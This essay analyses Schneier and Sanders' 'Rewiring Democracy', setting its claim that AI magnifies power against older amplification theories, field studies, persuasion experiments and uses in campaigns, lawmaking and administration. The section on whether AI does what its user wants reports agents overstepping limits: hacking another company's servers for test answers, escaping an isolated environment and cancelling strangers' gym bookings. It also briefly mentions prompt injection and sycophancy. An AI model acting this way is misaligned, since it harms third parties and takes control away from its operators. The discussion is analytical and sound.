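# AI as a power-magnifying technology in Schneier and Sanders' "Rewiring Democracy"

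## What the book claims about AI and power

*Rewiring Democracy*, a book about how artificial intelligence is changing democratic government, argues that AI magnifies the power of whoever uses it. On this view, what matters most is who controls AI, and whether power is concentrated among those who already hold it or spread among many people. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, had applied the idea of magnified power to the internet in a 2013 essay. He wrote the book with Nathan E. Sanders, a data scientist who began in astrophysics and has held fellowships at the Massachusetts legislature and at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. MIT Press published it in October 2025. It has 43 short chapters in seven parts: an introduction, five parts on election campaigns, legislators, public administration, courts and citizens, and a last part on what it would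 take for AI to benefit democracy.

Schneier and Sanders use the term "AI" broadly. In *Bruce Schneier*, a Plutopia News Network podcast episode about the book, the hosts summarise his definition as computer systems doing tasks that humans once did. That covers chatbots and the large language models behind them (programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it), as well as much older, more routine software. Sanders told the magazine Big Think, in the interview *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, that language models are one part of a continuum of technologies. This breadth makes the argument harder to assess, because a claim that is true of a route planner may be false of a program that sends email and spends money on its own.

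The book defines democracy just as sparely, as "an information system for turning individual preferences into group policy decisions", and then for executing those decisions. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks quotes this passage in her *Nature* review, *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (2025). Schneier came to the idea from computer security, which involves asking how a system fails and who could manipulate it. In *How AI is changing democracy* (2026), a podcast episode from Democracy Works, he said such a system needs information from which people form their preferences, ways for them to express those preferences, and a way to add them up. Gerrymandering and money in politics distort this process, and AI could change any part of it. Some reviewers think the definition leaves out much of what democracy is for, but it explains why Schneier and Sanders expect a technology that processes information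 to matter so much.

### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

Scott Douglas Jacobsen interviewed Schneier and Sanders in September 2025, a month before the book's publication. Sanders summarized its central claim by calling AI "fundamentally a power magnifying technology", meaning that it executes one person's command with more speed, scale, scope and sophistication than any one human could manage. The book treats these as the four dimensions in which AI exceeds unaided human work. Elsewhere, Schneier and Sanders use "power-enhancing" and "power-amplifying" to mean the same thing.

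Speed means making decisions faster. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Sanders gives the example of disability benefits in the United States, where he says tens of thousands of people die every year while waiting for a payout. He says the American bureaucracy has plenty of scale but has historically lacked speed, and that AI could provide it for less than it would cost the public to hire enough people.

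Scale means doing more tasks at the same time. Government surveillance is one example. States used to hire people to follow other people. Mobile phones made that unnecessary, but somebody still had to listen to the conversations. Schneier worries in the same interview that AI can do the listening too. A state could then spy on a whole population instead of having to pick targets.

Scope is the range of tasks AI is used for. In late 2024, the Biden administration's inventory of AI in federal agencies had more than 2,000 entries. Sanders told Democracy Works that one of them was the writing aid Grammarly, which an agency used for its email, while others helped administer benefits decisions in public insurance programmes.

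Sophistication is the number of considerations AI can weigh at once. Sanders estimates that people can hold five or perhaps seven ideas in their heads at a time, and AI could plausibly work with far more. Schneier and Sanders expect legislators to use this capacity to write more complex laws. A legislature that can work out a statute's details itself has less need to defer to the executive, so some power would move from administrators to lawmakers.

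Most of these are differences of degree. Propaganda is old, as Schneier often points out, but no government ever had enough people to produce as much of it as AI allows. He doesn't say when a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind, only that it depends on the application.

The four dimensions do not include quality. A December 2025 review, *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, criticizes the book for cataloguing AI products without evaluating how well they perform, and asks what use it is to do more, faster, if the results are no better. The criticism is fair, but it weakens the claim about power less than it weakens Schneier and Sanders' hopes for better government, since a ministry that wrongly refuses ten thousand applications in an afternoon has still exercised power. The book makes a similar point in a passage the review quotes, which applies the same four dimensions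 to bias, discrimination and exploitation by governments.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Power-magnifying" runs together three claims that could be true or false separately. The authors make all of them:

- AI carries out its user's purpose. Whatever you want to do, Schneier told Democracy Works, "it will help you do that better".
- Anyone who uses AI gains, weak or strong. "Both powerful and, relatively speaking, powerless people can benefit from this," Sanders said to Jacobsen.
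- Those with more resources gain more. AI lets all parties use their resources more efficiently, the book argues in a line quoted in *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, and this "especially benefits those with the most resources".

Schneier and Sanders often present AI's benefit to everyone as the hopeful half of their message, but their warning about the concentration of power doesn't follow from that benefit. In a hypothetical fight over a single bill, an industry lobby has ten units of political influence and a tenants' group has one. The outcome depends on each side's share of the total, and the lobby starts with 91%. If AI doubles the influence of both, the tenants can do twice as much as before, but the lobby still has 91%. If AI gives each side the same five extra units, perhaps because both now have a competent drafter of legal text, the lobby's share drops to 71%. If AI triples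 the lobby's influence and only doubles the tenants', the lobby's share rises to 94%.

Everyone gains in all of these cases, so the claim that anyone can benefit from AI is compatible with power becoming more concentrated, less concentrated, or neither. Someone who believed only that claim would have no particular reason to make concentration the central question, and might reasonably focus on getting more people to use AI. The claim that the well-resourced gain more does provide a reason, because it means that power will become more concentrated if nobody intervenes.

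The quoted line is weaker than it looks, though. If AI makes everyone's resources more efficient by the same factor, those with the most resources gain the most in absolute terms, but their share stays the same. The same is true of Schneier's tax example. He told Big Think that AI can both find and commit tax fraud, and that the amount of fraud is roughly proportional to income, so the rich get more of it. But gains proportional to income don't increase the rich's share. For power to become more concentrated, AI must multiply the resources of the powerful by a larger factor than everyone else's.

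Sanders told Jacobsen that the powerful "have many advantages to help them get the most magnification", which he attributes more to position than to money. The ruler of Dubai can promise to have AI draft a legislative plan, but Sanders has no authority to make law, so no future version of ChatGPT, however good, would let him do the same. *Democracy 2.0*, Schneier and Sanders' digest of the book for Next Big Idea Club, generalises the point. New leaders struggle to get their way through many layers of civil servants, whereas an executive can easily change the instructions of an AI model that automates the same work. Automation therefore gives the people at the top of a hierarchy more control over what happens at the bottom, while citizens outside it gain nothing comparable from subscribing to the same model.

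Schneier also describes a feedback loop in which the powerful gain more power, then use it to change the law to protect that power. He thinks this has already happened with large technology companies and social media. If he is right, even a small initial advantage could compound.

Schneier and Sanders argue from examples and from how institutions work, not from measurements, and they don't treat the outcome as fixed. In the chapter on negotiating legislation, again as quoted in *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, they write that AI "will tend to concentrate political influence" among elites unless democracies take steps to prevent it. By June 2026 they were blunter. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) calls the concentration of power, wealth and control among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk that AI poses. That claim is about the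 people who own AI, whereas the line about resources is about the people who use it, and a company can gain power over its customers even if every customer gains something too.

### Whether AI does what its user wants

The discussion so far assumes that AI carries out its user's purpose. If it doesn't, we can learn less about its effects by asking who uses it than Schneier and Sanders suggest.

In a 2026 review of the book, Robert Diab criticizes the comparison on which the assumption rests. Schneier and Sanders place AI in a long line of technologies that have shaped democracy, from the lottery machine of classical Athens through the railway and radio to the internet. Diab thinks this underrates what is new about AI. Language models transmit information, as older media did, but they also converse and act as agents, which he believes arguably gives them more potential to distort democratic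 communication. For example, a radio transmitter only broadcasts the speech a candidate wrote, but a language model can persuade her to change it, or answer voters in words she has never seen.

If people work out what they want partly by talking to an AI system, the system can shape their goals as well as carry them out. The August 2026 essay *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, on Schneier's website, concedes that major models are far more sycophantic than humans and tend to answer confidently without the knowledge to back it up. It blames developers for choosing to train models that please their users. Sanders had already told Jacobsen that the informed user of a corporate model knows it is "ultimately built to serve someone else, not them". By Schneier and Sanders' own account, then, a commercial AI system serves at least two parties, the user and the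 company that built it. In the same interview, Schneier mentioned a possible third, attackers who hide instructions in material that the system reads. He said nobody yet knew how to solve this problem, known as prompt injection.

*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a published excerpt from the book, describes a possible system that would know a voter's preferences as well as the voter does, or better, and vote on their behalf in real time. Schneier and Sanders warn that it could erode democratic instincts. The system would also have to infer what the voter wants before acting on it, and a voter who no longer follows the issues would struggle to notice a wrong guess.

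Agents are AI systems that pursue a given goal over many steps without checking back. In August 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR published Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes OpenAI agents pursuing aims their operators had not set, including a coordinated hack of another company.

Schneier has written about this incident with Raghavan, not Sanders. Their paper, *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), compares such agents to the genies of folklore, who grant a wish as worded and not as meant. OpenAI had asked for a high score on a hacking test, and the system tried to get the answers from someone else's servers. "Nobody instructed the AI to do any of this," they write. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what people ask for and what they mean. Their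 later essay, *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), adds the case of an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

These cases are consistent with AI magnifying power, since the agents got a great deal done. But they show that AI can increase what users are able to change without giving them control over the changes, and that strangers may be harmed as a result. This counts against Schneier and Sanders' fears as well as their hopes. An autocrat who uses AI to run the civil service centrally needs it to follow his instructions. If it sometimes does something else, he has less control than he expected, but a citizen can still lose her pension because the AI misread an instruction.

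Schneier and Sanders' likely reply, reconstructed from their essays and interviews, is that people and institutions choose what to deploy, where, and with which limits. Schneier told Jacobsen that how the technology works is a matter for science and engineering, "but we can steer how we implement and deploy it". When Big Think asked him how to handle AI's dangers, he suggested replacing the word "AI" in the question with "people". On this reading, the July hack reflects OpenAI's decision to switch off the model's usual safety filters for the test. Schneier also gave Democracy Works an example of deploying AI with its errors in mind. To clear a backlog of disability claims, an agency could let AI approve the easy cases but never refuse one, and leave everything else to human officials. The AI's only possible mistake would be to approve a payment to someone who didn't qualify.

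This answer seems right about responsibility, because someone decided to run the system and can be held accountable for it, but it is only partly convincing about control. The benefits scheme works because the agency fixes in advance a short list of things the AI can do, and no such list exists for an agent with passwords, an email account and a budget. OpenAI also made a sensible deployment decision when it put its model in an isolated environment without internet access, but the model got out. The claim about "whoever wields" AI therefore needs a condition, which is that users get more of what they want to the extent that they can limit or check what the system does. Checking takes money and expertise, but OpenAI had plenty of both, so this may be less of an advantage for the strong than one might expect.

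## Earlier accounts of technology as an amplifier

The idea that a new technology magnifies the power people already have is decades older than Schneier and Sanders' book. Researchers tested it in American city governments in the 1970s, and later writers applied it to the internet and to aid projects in poor countries. They mostly agree that technology does little on its own, but they disagree about who gains most from it, the question that matters for Schneier and Sanders' warning about concentrated power.

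### Reinforcement and amplification

By the mid-1970s most large American cities used computers to hold data on their finances, staff and residents, and scholars had competing theories about whether this would benefit professional managers, the planners who understood the machines, or elected politicians. Kraemer and Dutton compared these theories using data from 42 cities in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (1979). Investigators interviewed officials in each city and judged whether computing had raised or lowered their influence.

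Computing had affected at least one official's influence in about 80% of the cities, but no single group gained influence everywhere. Managers gained in 27% of cities and mayors in 19%, while city councils lost influence more often than they gained it. Kraemer and Dutton found that the effect varied with the form of government. Computing tended to help the mayor in cities with a strong mayor, and the manager in cities where the council hired one to run the government. In larger cities, where departments had more independence, it tended to help planners and departments at the top manager's expense.

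Their explanation is that whoever controls an organisation also decides which systems it gets and how they are used. They called this "reinforcement politics" and developed the argument with James Danziger and Rob Kling in a 1982 book, *Computers and Politics*. According to Agre's *Real-Time Politics* (2002), the book found that local politics shaped computing in ways that preserved the existing distribution of power. The book called computing a "conservative technology" and recommended giving the public more say in how local governments used it.

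Kraemer and Dutton acknowledge two limitations of their 42-city study. They had to infer a change over time from interviews at one point in time, and they studied power among officials, not the government's power over the public. Kling and Kraemer (1981), in *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, came closer to studying the latter with data from more than 700 city and county governments. These governments used computers mainly for internal efficiency and for basic functions such as finance and policing, and much less to give citizens more choice.

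The result for large cities also complicates Schneier and Sanders' claim that AI automation gives the people at the top of a hierarchy more control over those below. The claim seems right when the people at the top choose the system and write its instructions. But if departments can buy and configure their own systems, automation may make those departments harder to control.

Philip Agre, an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought researchers in the reinforcement literature asked too coarse a question. They typically start from a fault in the political system, such as low participation, and ask whether a new technology corrects it. They find that it doesn't, and conclude that nothing important has changed. Agre's alternative, the amplification model, starts from what he calls forces, the combined effects of what institutions already organise people to do.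 Parties adopt the technology to campaign, lobbyists to build coalitions, and activists to publicise protests. Because they use it for purposes they already had, the existing forces grow stronger. Agre writes that the internet "changes nothing on its own", but that the forces it amplifies might change something.

The reinforcement model and Agre's model often make the same predictions. The main difference is that the reinforcement model predicts no change in the basic structure of power, while Agre leaves that open. Forces that used to balance each other may stop doing so when both grow, and an institution built on the old balance can break down.

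Agre's best example is opinion research. Candidates try to assemble a majority without overextending their coalition, so they compete for a few voters in the middle. As cheaper computing lets both sides study those voters more closely, elections should get closer. Agre thinks this contributed to the closeness of the 2000 American presidential election, in which the result fell within the error margin of old voting machines. But the same research also helps whichever party draws electoral districts to pack them with like-minded voters, so that few seats are competitive. Agre argues that the second effect far outweighed the first in elections to Congress.

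The same technology therefore made some elections closer and others more lopsided, depending on who had the authority to draw the map. This is why Agre calls the question of what effect the internet has on politics "ill-posed". People use the internet in too many conflicting ways for anyone to add up the results.

I think Agre's account is the most careful of the older ones. Because he is so careful, though, he says where to look but predicts very little. Almost any outcome can be described afterwards as the amplification of some force, so the model is hard to refute unless somebody names the forces in advance.

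### Why the same tool does more for some people

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who worked on technology for poor communities, made a firmer prediction. Toyama, in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), argues that technology multiplies human capacity in the direction of human intent, and so tends to widen inequalities. He gives three reasons:

- **Differential access.** Richer people can afford to buy, maintain and replace technology, and companies design it for customers with money. Africa has an estimated 2,000 languages, but almost all the software in use there was in European ones.
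- **Differential capacity.** Education, social skills and connections let some people do more with the same tool.
- **Differential motivation.** People want different things from technology, and many use it for entertainment, not for self-improvement.

Toyama does not blame the poor for the third. Someone whose harvest has always depended more on pests, weather and the local seed merchant than on hard work may reasonably conclude that effort changes little.

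Toyama illustrates capacity with a thought experiment. An academic researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village each get a computer with an internet connection and 24 hours to raise as much money as they can for charity. The researcher would raise far more. Since the computers are identical, Toyama says, the difference must come from the people.

That's true, but it doesn't show that the computer made the inequality worse. The researcher would probably have raised more than the farmer even without a computer, and her proportional lead grows only if the computer multiplies her efforts more than the farmer's. This is plausible, because email makes it much easier to ask five hundred colleagues around the world for money, while the farmer's neighbours may not be online. But it is an extra assumption, and it might not hold for a different technology.

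Toyama's main real-world case is the telecentre, a kind of internet café that governments, charities and companies set up in poor communities. One centre in southern India reported saving a farmer more than $100 by putting him on a video call with an expert who rescued his okra crop, and advocates wanted a telecentre in each of India's 640,000 villages. But most telecentres failed to cover their running costs, and many closed within months or years.

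All three differentials contributed. Fees kept out the poorest, and in Indian villages the centre usually stood in the upper-caste part, which excluded lower-caste customers. The people who could operate a computer and read the mostly European-language internet were often educated young men, and they mostly played games and watched films. The few centres that did well generally had a capable and devoted person running them. Subsidised access only partly addressed the first differential and did not address the other two.

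In his 2013 essay *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, Schneier writes that technology magnifies power in general but that "rates of adoption are different". Dissidents, hackers and criminals have no bureaucracy to slow them down, so they learn to use a new technology first. Governments and large companies take longer, but when they catch up they have more power to magnify. For example, Syrian dissidents used Facebook to organise, and the government then used it to identify dissidents to arrest. Schneier calls this contest "quick vs. strong" and thinks most people belong to neither side. They lack the skill to evade large institutions, and the fighting harms them whoever wins.

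In *Power And The Internet* (2013), Schneier complicates this pattern by noting that the powerful can also change the internet itself, so catching up may include removing whatever gave the quick their advantage. In *The Quick vs the Strong* (2017), he also suggests that the pattern is cyclic. He thought trends then favoured the strong, but that newer technologies could favour the quick again within another twenty years.

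AI might be such a technology, but the argument assumes that the quick can get it as early as the strong can. Access to the early internet was fairly open. A technology that large companies build and rent out may give outsiders less of a head start.

### Equal and unequal multipliers

The disagreement is easier to see with hypothetical numbers, like those used for the industry lobby and the tenants' group. Suppose a small group starts with 10 units of influence and a large one with 100, and a technology multiplies each group's influence by some amount.

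| Multipliers (small, large) | Small group | Large group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 to 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 50 | 500 | 450 | 10 to 1 |
| 4 and 6 | 40 | 600 | 560 | 15 to 1 |
| 20 and 5 | 200 | 500 | 300 | 2.5 to 1 |

The gap grows in every case, even the last, where the small group does much better relative to its rival. Anyone who measures inequality by the gap will therefore conclude that amplification always increases inequality.

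In an election, as in the lobby's fight with the tenants, the ratio is usually the better measure because the two sides compete for a fixed number of votes. The ratio matters less when a group needs some minimum amount to act at all. If it takes 40 units to bring a lawsuit, a group that goes from 10 to 50 can now sue, even if its opponent has 500.

The 1982 finding that computing left the distribution of power unchanged corresponds to equal multipliers. Kraemer and Dutton's earlier version, in which computing "accentuates existing inequalities", is closer to 4 and 6. Toyama's three differentials are too, although he sometimes writes as if multiplication alone widened inequality, which is true only if inequality is measured by the gap. Agre doesn't predict any particular row. He would want to know the multiplier for each force, and would expect it to differ between presidential elections and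 congressional districts.

Schneier's account needs more than one row. At first only the small group has adopted the technology, so its multiplier might be 20 while the institutions' is 1, and it leads by 200 to 100. Then the institutions reach a multiplier of 5 and lead by 500 to 200. They have won in Schneier's sense, by having more power to magnify, but the small group is still much better off relative to them than it was at 10 to 1. For the institutions to end up with a larger relative lead than they began with, their multiplier has to exceed the small group's. Schneier does say that institutions use their power more effectively, which might be enough, but he doesn't separate this effect from that of having more power to begin with.

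### Whether AI can supply missing capacity

Toyama claimed that technology cannot substitute for missing human capacity. But a language model can write a fundraising appeal for the farmer, whereas a web browser can only show him how other people write them. If AI supplies skill as well as multiplying it, the capacity differential might shrink or even reverse. Field studies have found evidence in both directions.

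*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. About half were randomly given an adviser based on GPT-4, a 2023 language model, which they could message on WhatsApp. The others received ordinary business training guides. The adviser had no detectable average effect on revenues and profits over the next two months. But businesses that started above the median in performance did about 15% better than they would have without it, while those that started below did about 8% worse. In the version later published in *Management Science*, the estimated loss is nearly 10%. The evidence for the loss is stronger than for the gain, whose confidence interval includes zero.

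Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, around two dozen suggestions each on average. They differed in which suggestions they followed. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices or pay for advertising, which may not bring in enough customers to cover the cost. Stronger owners picked advice that suited their particular business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of electricity during blackouts. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it fits differential capacity very well, because everyone with the adviser had the same access and weaker owners were about as likely to use it as stronger ones.

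The study is also evidence against Schneier and Sanders' claim that the weak and the strong can both benefit, because the weaker owners' multiplier was less than one. If the groups in the table had the same 8% loss and 15% gain, their 10 and 100 would become 9.2 and 115, and the ratio between them would rise from 10 to 1 to 12.5 to 1.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found the opposite pattern among 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

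A larger experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba had similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 fairly new support agents, about half of whom got an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Weaker agents gained most. When the top fifth of agents had the assistant, their customers gave lower ratings and came back more often with the same problem. These agents were handling several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have disrupted a routine that already worked. On average, the assistant made customers happier but no less likely to return with an unsolved problem, so some of the improvement may have come more from the agents' manner than from better solutions.

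The most likely reason for the difference between Kenya and the call centres is who has to judge the AI's output. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had learned from successful agents' conversations, and the job was narrow enough that a novice could usually follow its suggestions safely. The Kenyan owners had to decide which of many plausible ideas would work for them. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call this the "judgement burden" and argue that AI helps weaker performers most when someone else does this judging.

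Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a British university, where a tutor checked AI-generated study materials before giving them to students. Average marks were 2.34 out of 50 higher than expected from the comparison groups, and roughly three-quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of the mark distribution. This fits their argument but doesn't establish it, because no group received unchecked AI materials and weaker students may have benefited just from having more to study. The average gain also weakens when they drop the lowest marks from the previous year, although the fall in the share of students below an important grade boundary remains.

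The capacity that matters for AI may also not be the kind that already powerful people have. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on self-study with a language model. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from it, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People without this skill gained little or did worse. If that holds more widely, AI could change how individuals rank instead of widening the gaps between them. This applies less to organisations, because rich ones can hire people who have the skill.

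I would be cautious about applying any of this to political power. A support agent who resolves more issues per hour gains no more say in running the company, and only the Kenyan study involves anything like a contest. Still, the judgement burden suggests which political uses of AI might help the weak. A tenant who fills in a form with an assistant tested by a legal charity is in much the same position as the economics students, while a first-time candidate who asks a chatbot how to spend a small campaign budget is more like a Kenyan shopkeeper.

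### Whether an amplifier can be neutral

The political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" is the classic argument against seeing technology as a neutral amplifier of whatever goes into it. Winner distinguished two ways a technology can favour a particular arrangement of power. First, its design may benefit one group over another, whether or not anyone intended it to. The mechanical tomato harvester, for example, suited large Californian growers who could afford one, and many smaller growers went out of business. Second, a technology may require a certain kind of authority, or at least fit much better with it. Winner thought the atomic bomb was the clearest case, since it requires a rigid chain of command.

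The first kind of bias is compatible with amplification. It means the design itself gives some people a larger multiplier. Toyama's point about software in European languages is an example. Kraemer and Dutton made a similar point about city computers, which they called "malleable" but "certainly not" apolitical.

Schneier has moved towards this view, or at least now emphasises it more. In his 2025 interview with Jacobsen, he stressed that people can steer how they deploy AI, which places the politics of AI mainly in how it is used. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, an essay from 30 November, Schneier (2026) quotes the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is neither good nor bad, "nor is it neutral", and says this is certainly true of AI. He writes that how far AI supports or diminishes human agency depends partly on what the technology makes possible, "but mostly on the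 economic system in which it is embedded".

These positions are compatible, because a technology with no fixed moral direction can still favour some people over others in the form in which companies sell it.

Schneier does not accept Winner's second kind of bias for AI. He thinks we can build systems that "distribute power rather than concentrate it", which would make the present arrangement optional. A critic might argue that the most capable models cost so much that only a few very large organisations will ever be able to run them. If so, a change of owner would only transfer the concentrated power to someone else.

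## What AI changes in elections, lawmaking, administration and courts

Agre expected a new technology to help different people in different institutions, and the cases Schneier and Sanders collected mostly fit that expectation. A candidate, a legislator, a benefits officer and a judge can all use the same language model, but they differ in what they are authorized to do with its output and in who can stop them.

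### Elections

In *Will AI break democracy or fix it?*, an excerpt from the book, Schneier and Sanders expect campaigns to use AI for "individual outreach to cultivate every journalist, every social media influencer, and every voter". They connect this with "flooding the zone", which means putting out so much content from so many angles that it crowds out everyone else's. The US military did something similar over the Iraq War by funding and coordinating networks of bloggers, and AI could now do most of that writing.

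The excerpt also predicts a change in what politicians promise. If each voter's news feed is personal, an elegant speech on general policy may reach hardly anyone, while the promise of a new park will reach the people who want one. Candidates would then have reason to make many narrow promises. Schneier and Sanders accept that open societies may not ban this kind of speech and suggest regulating the channels that distribute it.

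Some American campaigns already use AI for one-to-one outreach. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, a company called Convos texts voters in bulk and uses a chatbot trained on the candidate's website and past remarks to answer their questions. Most uses are more routine. In the survey behind Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 59% of campaign professionals used AI to draft copy and only 23% used it for voter targeting.

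Cheap AI tools also help candidates with little money or staff. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders mention a candidate for governor of Tokyo whose AI avatar answered more than 8,000 questions from voters. The candidate, software engineer Takahiro Anno, founded the party Team Mirai in May 2025. It won 11 seats and 6.9% of the vote in Japan's lower-house election of February 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Voters have held 16,000 policy interviews with the party's AI system. In *How Candidates Could Use AI for Good*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) report that party members have cited these interviews in committee hearings and changed the party's platform in response to voters.

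It is hard to know how much of this success AI explains. The party also campaigned on technology, calling for government chatbots and self-driving buses, according to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026). The electoral system mattered too. The party won all 11 of its seats through proportional representation and none in the 289 single-seat districts, according to Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026), so the same vote might have won nothing in an American congressional election. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party went from 198 seats to 316.

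American candidates say little about how they use AI, so Schneier and Sanders searched federal spending disclosures going back to 2020 for payments to AI vendors. *How American Political Campaigns Are Using AI*, posted on Schneier's blog in October 2026, reports at least $17 million in such payments across 523 candidates and campaigns. Very little went to the best-known AI companies. At least 80 campaigns and committees had paid OpenAI since 2024, but only about $50,000 in total, or roughly $600 each. At least 65 had paid Anthropic in 2026, and its Democratic customers outnumbered Republican ones by nearly two to one. Political texting firms earned far more, with AmplifAI taking $4.7 million in the 2022 election cycle alone. Campaigns paid about $3,000 in total for two popular generators of synthetic voices and images.

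The disclosures miss a great deal because consultants, media firms and other contractors don't have to itemise what they buy. Schneier and Sanders think most campaign AI use probably happens at these contractors. They cite the Wesleyan Media Project, which counted at least 164 political ads containing AI-generated media in this election cycle, backed by at least $80 million in ad spending. Even complete records would not show who gains, because a subscription costs a senator and a first-time candidate the same but may be worth much more to one of them. The disclosed spending is also small compared with the more than $180 million that AI developers and investors gave to political groups ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

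### What the persuasion experiments imply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI can change political opinions. In the study, 76,977 UK adults talked by text with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and afterwards. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

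A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, which suggests that being able to afford larger models gives a limited advantage. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. That should calm some fears about personalised propaganda, although the book's excerpt is mostly about getting into a voter's feed. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade, and any campaign can do that. However, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups.

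Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 replies, and they sent the one the second model rated highest. They conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations, which a volunteer campaign would struggle to collect.

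A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. AI beat them by 8.2, 5.9 and 4.6 points respectively. It still led the debaters after they were coached, but the lead vanished when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human, so speed and volume seem to explain most of the advantage.

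These figures suggest that AI helps the weaker campaign more, at least within a single conversation. Replacing amateurs with AI multiplies the effect by about 2.7, compared with about 1.9 for replacing professional canvassers. But the participants were paid to take part, and few voters will spend ten minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot unpaid. The effects also fade. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so a campaign needs to reach people close to the election or repeatedly, which is easier with fame and advertising money. If AI gives every campaign persuasive skill but getting voters' attention still takes money, rich campaigns could keep much of their lead. The book expresses a similar doubt in a line quoted in *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, which says the internet "hardly dented the competitive advantage that wealth and privilege provide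 to candidates".

### Lawmaking

A city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to help with a bill about water infrastructure. The bill passed in 2023, and Schneier and Sanders call it the first law known to have been written by AI. Dubai's ruler has promised a more ambitious legislative plan, which Sanders told Jacobsen would span local and federal law, with laws updated more often than traditional lawmaking allows.

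The two politicians may well be using similar models. The councillor used ChatGPT without asking anyone's permission, but he needed his colleagues' votes to make law, so AI helped him put a proposal to people who could refuse it. Dubai's ruler faces no legislature that can vote his plan down, so AI helps him issue more law.

Legislators with few staff have long relied on lobbyists for drafts, and Schneier and Sanders hope AI will offer help that carries fewer obligations. According to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), a fifth of American state legislative staff have reported using AI. The essay warns that if legislative offices use it mainly to turn the wishes of party leaders or interest groups into legal text, they will hand over power they could have kept.

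Lobbyists can use AI too. In chapter 17, on negotiating legislation, Schneier and Sanders describe AI working out which legislators should receive campaign donations to help get a bill passed. The example helps explain their warning in the same chapter about influence concentrating among the elite. Unlike a drafting assistant, which is useful to every legislator, a prediction of which donation will change a vote is useful only to people with money to donate.

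Citizens often have trouble finding out what their legislature is doing. Massachusetts legislators file about 8,000 bills a year. Sanders works on the Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement, which uses AI to explain these bills and the legislative process. Professional lobbyists already know most of this, so the benefit should go mainly to everyone else. But a citizen who understands a bill still has to get a legislator's attention. Sanders also worries about groups that refuse to use AI on principle, because their opponents will then have capabilities they lack.

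AI may also help legislators check the executive. Japan's government spent about 540 million yen on Govbot, a chatbot that answers questions about public services from a prepared list. In late 2026 Anno built an equivalent in about an hour during a live broadcast, according to TV Asahi's *5.4億円の行政相談システム AI活用1時間で作成できたと問題提起* (2026). The demonstration left out most of the cost of running a public service, such as security and upkeep. But a party with a dozen seats could hardly have challenged the spending so effectively when software took months to build.

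Sanders goes further and imagines legislatures enacting an AI model instead of a text, so that the model could interpret the law for any future case. This might not work because, as Diab notes, legislators often leave provisions vague when they can't agree, and let the courts decide later what they mean. Removing the ambiguity would mean settling those disagreements, which would give a lot of power to whoever trained the model.

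### Administration

Schneier and Sanders hope, first, that AI can speed up administration. Besides the scheme in which AI could approve disability claims but never refuse them, Sanders wants legislatures to set deadlines for routine benefit decisions and let agencies meet them with AI or more staff. In tax enforcement, AI could help the understaffed Internal Revenue Service find fraud. Schneier points out in *AI Is a Power Amplifier* that Congress chose to underfund the service, and that technology can't fix a political decision.

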